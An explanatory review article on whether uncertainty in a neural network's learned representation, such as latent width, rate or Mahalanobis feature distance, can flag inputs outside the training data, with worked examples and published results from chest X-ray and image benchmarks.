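# Can the uncertainty of a learned representation show that an input lies outside the training data?

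## What unfamiliar means, and which uncertainties a representation offers

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers and then turns that list into probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Engineers fit it to a finite collection of examples, the training data, and usually test it on more examples from the same source. In use, it also receives inputs from other sources. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with identifying those inputs, typically by computing a score for every input and flagging the ones whose score passes a threshold. Many of these scores measure uncertainty, and several of them are computed from the list of numbers inside the network instead of from the final probabilities.

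Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, describe how hospital staff who label X-rays by hand can mix up images of different body parts, so that an X-ray of a knee reaches a program that looks for lung disease. They trained one widely used program, CheXnet, on chest X-rays from a public collection and then tested it. CheXnet gives a separate score to each of 14 findings and to "no finding", but has no score for "not a chest". Without a separate detector, it discarded none of the non-chest X-rays.

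Now suppose that the image shows a badly blurred chest. Which number inside the model should change? A radiologist would want a warning for both this image and the knee, though not obviously the same one. The knee image is sharp and easy to recognize but contains no lungs, while the blurred image shows lungs without the detail needed to settle the diagnosis.

### From image to answer

Most classifiers have two parts. The encoder is a long stack of layers that converts the image into a representation, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. These numbers are also called features, and the space they lie in is called latent space. The classifier head, often a single layer, converts the representation into scores for the classes. Wollek and colleagues built their version of CheXnet by replacing the last layer of an existing image network with a new one of 15 outputs. Everything before that layer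 is the encoder.

In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues define a representation as a mapping under which simple distances, such as the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, correspond to differences in meaning between the inputs. Two images of chests with pneumonia should be close together, and an image of a healthy chest should be further away. But training a classifier on chest images does not determine where it will place an image of a knee.

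Some encoders output a distribution instead of a point. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder assigns each image a mean and a standard deviation along every latent coordinate. The model draws a random sample from that distribution, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the sample. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises distributions that differ from a fixed reference, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training needs no labels, and engineers can attach a classifier head afterwards.

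### Latent width, feature distance and disagreement

The word "uncertainty" covers at least three different quantities here, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Latent width is the spread of the distribution that an encoder assigns to a single input. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, compute it by averaging the standard deviations over all *D* latent coordinates:

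$$u(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j(x)$$

The width *u* is the most direct candidate for a number that should grow as an image deteriorates. But when Catoni and colleagues blurred chest X-rays step by step, *u* in a standard VAE stayed low and almost constant, even after the original image had become unrecognisable.

Latent width may also express how many readings an input allows. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss an image of a two-digit number with part of the first digit missing, so that it could show 17 or 47. A single point near the other 17s would leave out the second reading, and a point halfway between the 17s and the 47s would be close to neither. A spread-out distribution can cover both. Whether the width also grows for an input unlike anything in the training data is a separate question.

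Feature distance can be computed without a distribution for each input. Engineers run the training data through the encoder, record the resulting features, and measure how far a new input's features lie from them. The Mahalanobis distance, a common version, measures the distance to the nearest class centre relative to the training data's spread in each direction. Six units along a direction in which the data typically vary by three count the same as two units along a direction in which they vary by one. Feature density measures how concentrated the training data are around the new input's features. Both measures depend on the encoder giving knees and chests different features, and researchers call the failure to do so feature collapse.

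Measuring disagreement requires several models. An engineer can, for example, train the same network five times from different random starting points and compare the predictions for one input. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small two-class data set that many different boundaries separate equally well. The boundaries agree on the training points and differ in the regions that hold no points, so disagreement at a new input suggests that the training data did not determine the answer there. This disagreement is a property of the predictions and depends only indirectly on the representation. If the models share one encoder and differ only in their heads, their disagreement cannot reflect information that the encoder has discarded.

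### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain for two broad reasons. Ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, arises when the input itself fits several answers, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. The blurred chest X-ray is clearly ambiguous, and training on more X-rays would not restore the missing detail. If the training images were all sharp, the model may also have epistemic uncertainty about it.

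The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, a shadow that is ambiguous in a frontal X-ray may become clear when a side view is added.

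Predictive uncertainty, meaning how undecided the final prediction is, lumps the two together. Its usual measure is entropy. In bits, entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes share it equally. With *M* models, where model *m* assigns the probabilities *p<sub>m</sub>*, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two terms:

$$H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(y\mid x)\right] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big[p_m(y\mid x)\big] + I(y;m\mid x)$$

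The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model was right, so researchers treat it as a measure of ambiguity. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It is large when knowing which model is right would greatly reduce uncertainty about the answer, and researchers treat it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

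The example below applies the formula to two models and two classes. Each row gives the probability that each model assigns to "disease" and what follows from those probabilities.

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

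The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so it cannot distinguish the cases. In the first row, both models predict 50/50, and the formula attributes all of the uncertainty to ambiguity. In the second row, the models are nearly certain of opposite answers, so almost all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The third row shows a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss. The models favour opposite answers, which looks like real disagreement, but the mutual information is small because each model is also uncertain.

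A worse case is when all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, because the split then gives no sign of the error. If both models assign 99% to lung disease when the input is a knee, the total entropy is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero. The formula can only divide the uncertainty in the models' predictions, and here there is almost none.

This is also a reason to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from being out of distribution, although people often use one to test the other. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) explain in *probly* that people do this because an input from an unseen distribution is the prototypical case of ignorance, so good epistemic uncertainty should be higher there. Mucsányi and colleagues accept such tests only as a proxy. Whether an input comes from the training distribution depends only on the input and that distribution, whereas epistemic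 uncertainty depends on which models count as plausible.

### Edges, gaps, corruption and new classes

Like "uncertain", "unfamiliar" can mean more than one thing. If a training set holds chest X-rays from thousands of adults and a handful of teenagers, a fourteen-year-old's X-ray lies at the edge of the data, where examples are sparse. The few similar X-rays may well still be enough to determine the right answer.

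A gap is an unsampled region between well-sampled ones. Catoni and colleagues made inputs of roughly this sort by merging two handwritten digits, such as a 0 and a 1, in varying proportions. An image halfway between the two doesn't properly belong to either class, so it is ambiguous as well as unsampled, and a rise in a signal there could come from either property. In the standard VAE, the width peaked clearly in the middle for only 14 of the 45 pairs of digits.

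Corruption, such as blur, noise or smoke in front of a surgical camera, leaves the correct answer unchanged but damages the evidence for it. An image of a new class can be clear, but the correct answer is missing from the list of options. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls the first covariate shift and the second semantic shift, and treats them as separate axes. A driving system faces a semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle, and a covariate shift when it recognizes all the objects on the road but has to work at night. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts unfamiliar inputs into families instead of giving them all one label, because different kinds need different remedies.

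We have no general reason to expect a single score to catch all four. For example, suppose feature distance is measured in a representation with one coordinate, where healthy lungs cluster around −5 and diseased ones around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. If an engineer fits one bell curve to all the data, its centre lies at 0, in the gap between the groups. An input at 0 then has a distance of zero and looks more typical than the actual patients do. If the engineer instead fits a separate curve to each class, the same input lies five standard deviations from both centres, so the score can detect it. The score would still miss a new disease whose X-rays land at +5, where the known disease lies.

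Latent width and disagreement between models can also miss unfamiliar inputs. A width that tracks ambiguity may not grow for a sharp picture of a knee, even if the training data contained no knees. Models that all continue the same trend beyond the edge of the training data will agree there, whether or not the trend holds.

### Near and far, and how to keep score

Researchers grade OOD inputs from near to far by how closely they resemble the training data. In *COOkeD* (2025), near OOD data differ on only one of the two axes, by bringing new classes, while far OOD data also look markedly different. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) give medical examples in *OpenMIBOOD*. For a classifier that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans, a brain scan with a stroke lesion is near OOD and a heart scan is far OOD.

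Corrupted inputs fit this scale badly, and researchers disagree on how to treat them. *COOkeD* counts known classes with a changed appearance as familiar, because a classifier should be able to handle them. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to distinguish such inputs from ordinary familiar data, because medical training sets are often too small for a classifier to become robust. The definition therefore affects how a detector's results should be read. Flagging every blurred X-ray is correct under Gutbrod and colleagues' definition, but under *COOkeD*'s it produces false alarms.

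These comparisons often report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input above a random familiar one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

Suppose that 20 familiar X-rays have feature distances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and that five foreign images have distances of 8.5, 15.5, 21, 22 and 30. That makes 100 pairs of one foreign and one familiar image. The foreign image at 8.5 outscores 8 familiar ones, the one at 15.5 outscores 15, and each of the others outscores all 20. The total is 83 pairs out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.83. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept 19 of the 20 familiar images, which puts it between 19 and 20. Two of the five foreign images fall below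 it, and FPR95 is 40%. An AUROC that looks respectable can thus go together with a detector that misses two intruders in five. (It is worth checking which group a paper treats as the one to catch. If the threshold has to catch 95% of the foreign images instead, it must drop below 8.5, and the error rate becomes the 60% of familiar images that now set off the alarm.)

Wollek and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using features from the layer just before CheXnet's output and reached an average AUROC of 0.982 on three collections of X-rays of other body parts. By this measure, a knee looks like an easy case. A score based on the largest raw output of the classifier head reached 0.726. The representation therefore contained information that a knee is foreign, much of which was missing from the classifier's output.

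The same kind of score does far worse when unfamiliar images differ more subtly from the familiar ones. In *CLASP*, Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026) treated normal chest X-rays and ones with pneumonia as the familiar data and measured Mahalanobis distance in the features of UniMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text. The AUROC was 1.00 for ordinary photographs and 0.9997 for children's chest X-rays, but only 0.62 for chest X-rays with findings other than pneumonia. With a second medical network, that last figure fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The perfect result on photographs is the least useful because, as Wollek and colleagues point out, photographs do not normally enter a radiology department's image pipeline.

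*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) may explain this pattern. It argues that detectors meant to find new classes rely mostly on changes in appearance, which are large in far OOD data and small or absent in near OOD data. A simple statistical model of low-level image features detected changes in appearance almost perfectly. If this explanation is right, a high score on far OOD data is weak evidence that a representation registers new content.

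Researchers disagree about which part of a model should reveal an unfamiliar input. Some hold that the latent distribution should widen on such inputs, and that better modelling can fix an encoder when it doesn't. Others rely on distance, arguing that a well-built representation places new inputs away from the training data, whatever the width or the final prediction does. Still others reject both positions because a classifier is trained only to tell known classes apart, so its features and confidence need not show that an input is unfamiliar. For all of them, the practical question is whether the chosen measure can lower the rate of wrong answers, for instance by letting the classifier decline to answer (selective classification).

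## The view that the latent distribution itself shows unfamiliarity

The expectation that a latent distribution should widen on unfamiliar inputs comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a hidden description *z* gives rise to an image *x*. For a chest X-ray, *z* might record the size of the heart and the density of the lungs. A model starts with a prior, the distribution *p*(*z*) over descriptions before it receives any image. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the image to give the posterior, the distribution over descriptions afterwards:

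$$p(z\mid x) \propto p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$$

The likelihood *p*(*x*|*z*) is the probability of the image *x* given the description *z*. If a fault leaves the image completely black, every description fits it equally well, so the likelihood is the same for all *z* and the posterior equals the prior. The prior is broad because it has to cover every patient, so the latent distribution for a black image should be broad too.

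Catoni and colleagues turn this argument into requirements they can test by changing an image's contrast. At zero contrast, the posterior must equal the prior. As contrast rises, the posterior means should move away from the prior and from one another, and the posterior should narrow. A standard VAE trained on patches of natural images met the requirements for the means but not for the width. Their explaining-away VAE addresses this defect.

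The argument covers only inputs that carry no evidence, but an unfamiliar input may carry plenty. Suppose a hidden number *z* has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model observes *x* = 3*z* plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The posterior for *z* then has mean 0.3*x* and a standard deviation of about 0.32. An observation of 13.3 is more than four standard deviations from the mean of *x*. It moves the posterior mean to 4 but leaves the posterior standard deviation at 0.32, the same as for an ordinary observation. If a fault removes the signal and leaves only noise, a model that takes the fault into account has a posterior standard deviation of 1 whatever it observes.

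Even with perfect Bayesian inference, the posterior widens when evidence is missing but may only shift when the evidence is strange. Detecting both cases requires looking at the whole distribution.

### Training an encoder to output a distribution

Computing the exact posterior is usually infeasible because it requires adding up the likelihood over every possible *z*. The VAE of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trains an encoder to approximate it. For each training image, the engineer maximises

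$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi;x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *q<sub>φ</sub>*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution that the encoder, with weights *φ*, produces for the image. The decoder, with weights *θ*, assigns the probability *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*|*z*) to the original image given a latent *z*. 𝔼 is an average over *z* drawn from the encoder's distribution, so the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the fixed prior *p*(*z*) and is zero only when the two are identical.

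This objective is also why researchers interpret the width of the encoder's distribution as the width of a Bayesian posterior. The objective is a lower bound on log *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*), the log-probability of the image under the model, and the gap equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. With the decoder held fixed, raising the objective therefore moves the encoder's distribution closer to the posterior, but training optimizes the objective only on training images.

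The variational information bottleneck (VIB) applies the same idea to classifiers. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, start from a trade-off between two amounts of mutual information, *I*(*Z*;*Y*) − *βI*(*Z*;*X*). The representation *Z* should reveal as much as possible about the label *Y* and as little as possible about the rest of the input *X*. Neither quantity is easy to compute for images, so they replace each with a bound and minimise

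$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big\}$$

The sum runs over *N* training examples, each with an input *x<sub>n</sub>* and a label *y<sub>n</sub>*. The encoder is now *p*(*z*|*x<sub>n</sub>*), the classifier head is *q*(*y*|*z*), and *r*(*z*) is the reference distribution, which serves as the prior. The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over random draws from the encoder. *β* (zero or more) sets how strongly the encoder is penalized for departing from the reference. A VAE is a special case of the version without labels, with *β* = 1.

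The choice of *β* largely determines the widths. When Alemi and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lowering *β* towards 0 shrank the widths towards 0, and raising it spread the latent distributions until the classes overlapped. With *β* at 0.001, the network had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply, because the representation carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. An engineer can therefore learn little from a width of 0.3 without comparing it with the widths the same trained model gives to familiar inputs.

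### The rate can contradict the width

The Kullback-Leibler term in both objectives has a name of its own, the rate. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, trace the name to coding theory: the rate is the number of extra bits needed to encode samples from the encoder with a code designed for the reference distribution. They average it over a data set, but it also has a value for each input, and that value can serve as an OOD score. For one coordinate with mean *μ* and width *σ*, measured against N(0,1), it is

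$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

When the coordinates are independent, the total rate is the sum of their individual rates. The table shows three worked cases. Rates are in nats because the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Input | Mean | Width | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Image that the encoder places far out | 4 | 0.3 | 8.75 |
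| Black image, latent back at the prior | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The black image is the most suspicious by width, with the other two tied, but the least suspicious by rate, below even the ordinary image. Flagging high rates therefore catches the second image and accepts the black one, while flagging large widths does the reverse. The measures conflict because Bayes' rule requires the latent distribution to return to the prior when evidence is missing, and the rate is zero exactly when the two distributions match. An encoder can output widths above 1, which raises the rate again (to 0.81 for mean 0 and width 2), but missing evidence does not justify such widths.

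A latent at the prior can also mean that the model never used its latent space. In a small artificial problem, Alemi and colleagues trained a VAE with a decoder powerful enough to reproduce the data without the latent. The model matched the data distribution almost perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats, although the true latent variable carried 0.5 nats of information about the data. Such a model gives every input, including its training data, nearly the maximum width, so the width cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

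Researchers have since used different parts of the rate. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compute it separately for each latent coordinate of a VAE trained on driving scenes. They want to identify which feature of a scene, such as heavy rain, has left the training range, so that a car can switch to radar when its camera becomes unreliable. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) drops the width and uses only the squared means in a three-dimensional latent space. Its score rises as drifting magnets distort a beam. A black image whose latent returned to the prior would also score zero with this method.

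In *Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors*, Kim and Park (2026) write the rate as an energy minus an entropy, plus a constant. The energy is low where the prior is dense, and the entropy grows as the latent distribution spreads out. They replace the bell-curve prior with a learned one in which the latent coordinates interact. When they trained the model on a single digit class, scores from the learned energy function separated that class from the other digits and provided information beyond the reconstruction error.

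### The rate in a classifier of clothes

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) ran an early test of the rate in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*. They trained a VIB classifier with three latent dimensions on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes. The reference was a mixture of 200 Gaussians, rather than N(0,1), and the network learned their positions and shapes during training.

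They compared the rate with the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. The baseline was a similar network without the bottleneck, tested both as trained and with temperature scaling, which here divided the head's raw outputs by 100 before converting them to probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each kind of OOD image and, in the last row, for detecting the classifier's mistakes on ordinary clothes.

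| What the score should pick out | VIB, rate | VIB, entropy | Baseline, entropy | Baseline, scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.976 | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.992 |
| MNIST digits | 0.927 | 0.832 | 0.732 | 0.889 |
| Clothes flipped top to bottom | 0.897 | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.921 |
| Clothes flipped left to right | 0.687 | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| The classifier's own errors | 0.847 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.747 |

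Within the VIB network, the rate detects all four kinds of unfamiliar image better than entropy does. For digits, it also cuts FPR95 from 63.3% to 27.3%. Entropy is better at detecting the classifier's own errors. A shirt that looks much like a coat can lie in a densely populated part of the latent space, where its rate is low, and still be hard to classify. Entropy measures this difficulty directly. In the baseline, temperature scaling likewise improves the detection of unfamiliar images but makes the detection of errors much worse.

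The comparison with the scaled baseline weakens the case for VIB. Dividing by 100 requires no change to the training, yet it did better than the rate on noise and on upside-down clothes. The rate won clearly only on digits. (Scaling improved the VIB network's entropy too, though the published tables omit those figures.)

The AUROC for clothes flipped left to right is low partly because the test included many images that were not unfamiliar in any useful sense. A mirrored T-shirt is still an ordinary T-shirt, and for most classes the rates of mirrored and original images overlapped heavily. The method did succeed on sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Nearly all the shoes in the collection point the same way, so mirrored shoes were unfamiliar and their rates rose markedly.

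Individual images suggest that the rate and the entropy measure different things. One handbag had a high rate, apparently because of its unusually long handle, although the network classified it as a handbag with certainty. Other images had low rates but predictions split evenly between two classes. In a two-dimensional version of the model, Alemi and colleagues mixed 10,000 upside-down images with 10,000 ordinary ones and looked at the ten with the highest rates. Only five were upside down. Two of the others each showed two pairs of trousers, and the network classified both images correctly.

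The rate also combines the latent distribution's position and width, and the study does not report width separately. Its results support the claim that the latent distribution contains information about unfamiliarity, but they do not show whether the distribution widened.

### From one reference distribution to a codebook

A fixed reference can also make an input in a gap look normal, just as a single bell curve fitted to two groups makes values between them look normal. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) calls such gaps in the latent space "holes" and recommends learning the prior or separately estimating the distribution of the encoded training data.

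Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, take the second route further. Rate-distortion theory asks how far one can compress data for a given loss of detail. They apply it to the encoder's outputs, treating each training image's entire latent distribution as one item to compress. The result is a codebook of *k* typical distributions *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q<sub>k</sub>*, and the uncertainty of a new input is its average divergence from them:

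$$u(x) = \sum_{\kappa=1}^{k} \pi_x(\kappa)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q_\kappa(z)\big)$$

The weight *π<sub>x</sub>*(*κ*) is the probability of assigning the input to code *κ*. It decreases exponentially as the divergence grows, so the nearest code usually gets most of the weight. Training alternates between adjusting the network, reassigning the images and moving the codes. The method reduces to VIB when there is a single code, and it would compress nothing if there were one code per training image.

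To see what the codebook changes, suppose an encoder places two classes at −1.5 and +1.5 and gives each image a distribution of width 0.3, while the codebook holds a bell curve of width 0.4 at each point.

| Input | Mean | Width | Rate against N(0,1) | Divergence from the nearest code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Image in the hole | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 7.10 |
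| Black image | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8.74 |

Comparing the inputs with N(0,1) ranks them exactly backwards, but comparing them with the codes makes both problem inputs stand out. This includes the black image, because its broad distribution is a poor match for codes fitted to narrow ones. The conflict between width and rate therefore depends on the reference, and a reference fitted closely to the training data can remove it. This still requires the encoder to place the foreign input away from the codes.

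Apostolopoulou and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its AUROC was 0.986 when the OOD images were photographs of house numbers and 0.922 when they came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. An ensemble of five separately trained networks scored 0.970 and 0.916 but was about five times the size. Plain VIB scored 0.715 and 0.663, far below an ordinary network's 0.956 and 0.892.

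VIB did poorly here, although it had looked promising on images of clothes. The VIB figures come from a paper on a competing method, and the house-number result varied a good deal between training runs. Still, the VIB model's reference distribution had ten components, as many as the codebook had codes, so a shortage of components cannot explain the gap. Apostolopoulou and colleagues attribute the gap to their training procedure and to their comparison of entire latent distributions, whereas VIB with a mixture uses random samples.

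On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, the codebook reached 0.743 for photographs chosen to lie outside those classes, against 0.642 for the ensemble. The codebook also predicted the classifier's mistakes slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.861. For that test, an extra training term pushed misclassified training images away from the codes. A latent score can thus also be trained to predict errors, if the training includes examples of them. On CIFAR-10, the network soon classified every training image correctly, which left no such examples. The ensemble still predicted mistakes better there, with 0.951 against 0.930.

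### Learning a width without a prior

Many widely used encoders output only a point, but researchers can try to add a width afterwards. *A Simple Framework for Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (Wu and Goodman, 2020) does this for contrastive encoders, which learn without labels by placing two altered copies of the same image close together and different images far apart. Ideally, this training spreads the images evenly over a sphere. Wu and Goodman argue that feature density is then of little use because every region is about equally full.

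They freeze the encoder and train a second network to attach a variance to each point. It takes two groups of images and combines each group into one average, weighting every image by the inverse of its variance. Training then maximises the agreement between the two averages. Suppose that a group has two members, at 1 and −0.5 along some coordinate. With equal variances, they average 0.25. If the network gives the second a variance ten times as large, the average moves to 0.86. The network can therefore improve its score by assigning large variances to images that drag the average off course. No term pulls the distribution towards a prior, so the argument from Bayes' rule does not apply here. The width is closer to a learned judgement of how unrepresentative an image is. (Probabilistic embeddings, a related family, also attach a distribution to each image.)

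The method worked well on clearly foreign images. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.985, close to the 0.992 of a Mahalanobis detector that used class labels. With house numbers as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, its AUROC fell to 0.864, while the Mahalanobis detector's was 0.993.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 images were harder to detect, with AUROCs ranging from 0.524 for frost to 0.710 for random noise. Changes in brightness shifted the average width (*p* = 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup>), yet the AUROC was only 0.636. With enough images, even a tiny shift in the average becomes statistically significant, but it may be too small to identify which individual images are corrupted.

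Wu and Goodman also tried a version with one shared variance for all coordinates. This reduced the AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-100 from 0.945 to 0.536, hardly better than chance. The useful information was evidently in how the variances differed between coordinates, which is a reason to be cautious about any score that averages them.

The images with the largest variances within ImageNet were crowded scenes, partly hidden objects and tiny crops, all from the training collection. Variance therefore rises for difficult familiar images as well as for unfamiliar ones, so an engineer cannot use it to tell the two apart.

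### Building in the return to the prior

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning*, Ju (2025) builds the return to the prior into the architecture by placing a layer of Gaussian processes in the middle of an autoencoder. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it predicts by comparing a new input with a set of stored reference points. Its variance combines the uncertainty carried over from the reference points with the uncertainty that would remain at the new input even if the function's values at those points were known exactly.

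Many implementations of stacked Gaussian processes keep only the first part. Far from every reference point, the comparison yields nothing, so this part shrinks to zero and the model becomes most certain exactly where it knows least. Restoring the second part corrects this. For a single reference point at distance *d*, it equals

$$V(d) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

where *σ<sub>f</sub>*² is the prior variance and *ℓ* is the distance over which the function typically changes. The variance is 0 at the reference point, 63% of the prior variance at a distance of *ℓ* and 98% at 2*ℓ*. Here the width does grow with unfamiliarity, by construction. The distance, however, is between features that ordinary convolutional layers have already computed, so feature collapse in those layers would keep both *d* and the width small.

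*Variational Routing* (2026) applies this approach to mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks. The router predicts a distribution over its own scores, and the paper uses the total variance of that distribution as one of several OOD signals. It tests these signals with one set of exam-style questions as familiar data and others, including medical questions, as unfamiliar data.

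Even if the width of a latent distribution ranks inputs correctly, using it to flag unfamiliar inputs requires a threshold. *ELVAE* (2026) extends a VAE with a learned measure of how much evidence supports each latent distribution. Of the scores tested, this measure best ranked inputs by their sensitivity to disturbances of the latent. But the ranking holds within a class, and the paper warns that it does not provide an uncertainty threshold comparable across classes, so the same value may be alarming for one class and routine for another.

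## The view that distance in a learned representation shows unfamiliarity

Researchers who rely on distance compare a new input's features with those of the training data and treat a large distance as the sign of an unfamiliar input, rather than using a width predicted by the network. Their standard for how a model should behave is the Gaussian process. Ju placed one inside an autoencoder, but a Gaussian process can also make predictions by itself.

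Suppose a Gaussian process has one training point, at 0, observed without noise. Its kernel, which sets how closely the values at two inputs are related, is *k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/2). With this kernel, the variance formula from Ju's layer reduces to 1 − exp(−*x*²), which is 0.22 at *x* = 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The observed value does not appear in the formula, so the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. The variance also rises in gaps between training inputs. With two training points, at −1.5 and 1.5, it is 0.79 at 0, even though 0 is the average of the training inputs.

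This works because the distance between two numbers is meaningful, whereas the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images usually means little. Shifting an X-ray slightly to the left, for example, changes most of its pixels without changing anything about the patient. The distance view therefore needs an encoder, and much of the work on it concerns what properties the encoder must have.

### Distance from the data and distance from the boundary

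An ordinary classifier head multiplies the features by a list of weights for each class, so its confidence depends mostly on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes. An input can be far from that boundary and also far from every training example.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give an argument for why a classifier should take the second distance into account. Training data reveal nothing about the right answers outside the region they come from, so they assume the worst: an opponent may choose those answers to make the classifier's predicted probabilities look as bad as possible. Under the usual ways of scoring such probabilities, the best defence with *C* classes is

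$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,\ \text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar}) + \tfrac{1}{C}\,P(\text{unfamiliar})$$

If a two-class model assigns 98% to disease but the input has only a 10% chance of being familiar, the prediction should be 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 50%, or about 55%. This calculation requires a probability of familiarity, which Liu and colleagues propose to base on the input's distance from the training data.

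Their formal definition of that distance is the average squared distance to all the training data. This is an odd choice because it makes gaps in the data look familiar, as a single bell curve does. For the healthy and diseased lungs centred at −5 and +5 in the earlier example, the average is 26 in the empty middle and 51 at the centre of either group. The Gaussian process avoids this problem because nearby training points dominate its variance, and the practical methods avoid it by comparing an input with the nearest class or the nearest examples.

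### Class centres and nearest neighbours

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to apply the Mahalanobis distance to a classifier that is already trained. They run the training data through the encoder *f* once and compute the mean *μ<sub>c</sub>* of each class's features. They also compute a single covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how the features spread around their class means, for all the classes together. The score for a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

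$$d(x) = \min_c\; (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The justification starts from softmax, which a classifier head uses to convert raw outputs into probabilities. If each class's features follow a bell curve and all the curves have the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such curves. This inference is not conclusive, because other distributions lead to the same form. They did find that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the original classifier. This suggests that the means are sensible, but it is weaker evidence about regions far from all of them.

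In their test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. When the score was the largest class probability, 67.5% of house-number images were also accepted as familiar (the FPR95). The plain Mahalanobis distance reduced this to 45.5%. Two refinements accounted for most of the total improvement, lowering the rate to 3.6%. One alters each image very slightly to reduce its distance, which pushes the scores of familiar and foreign images further apart. The other combines distances from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on separate validation examples.

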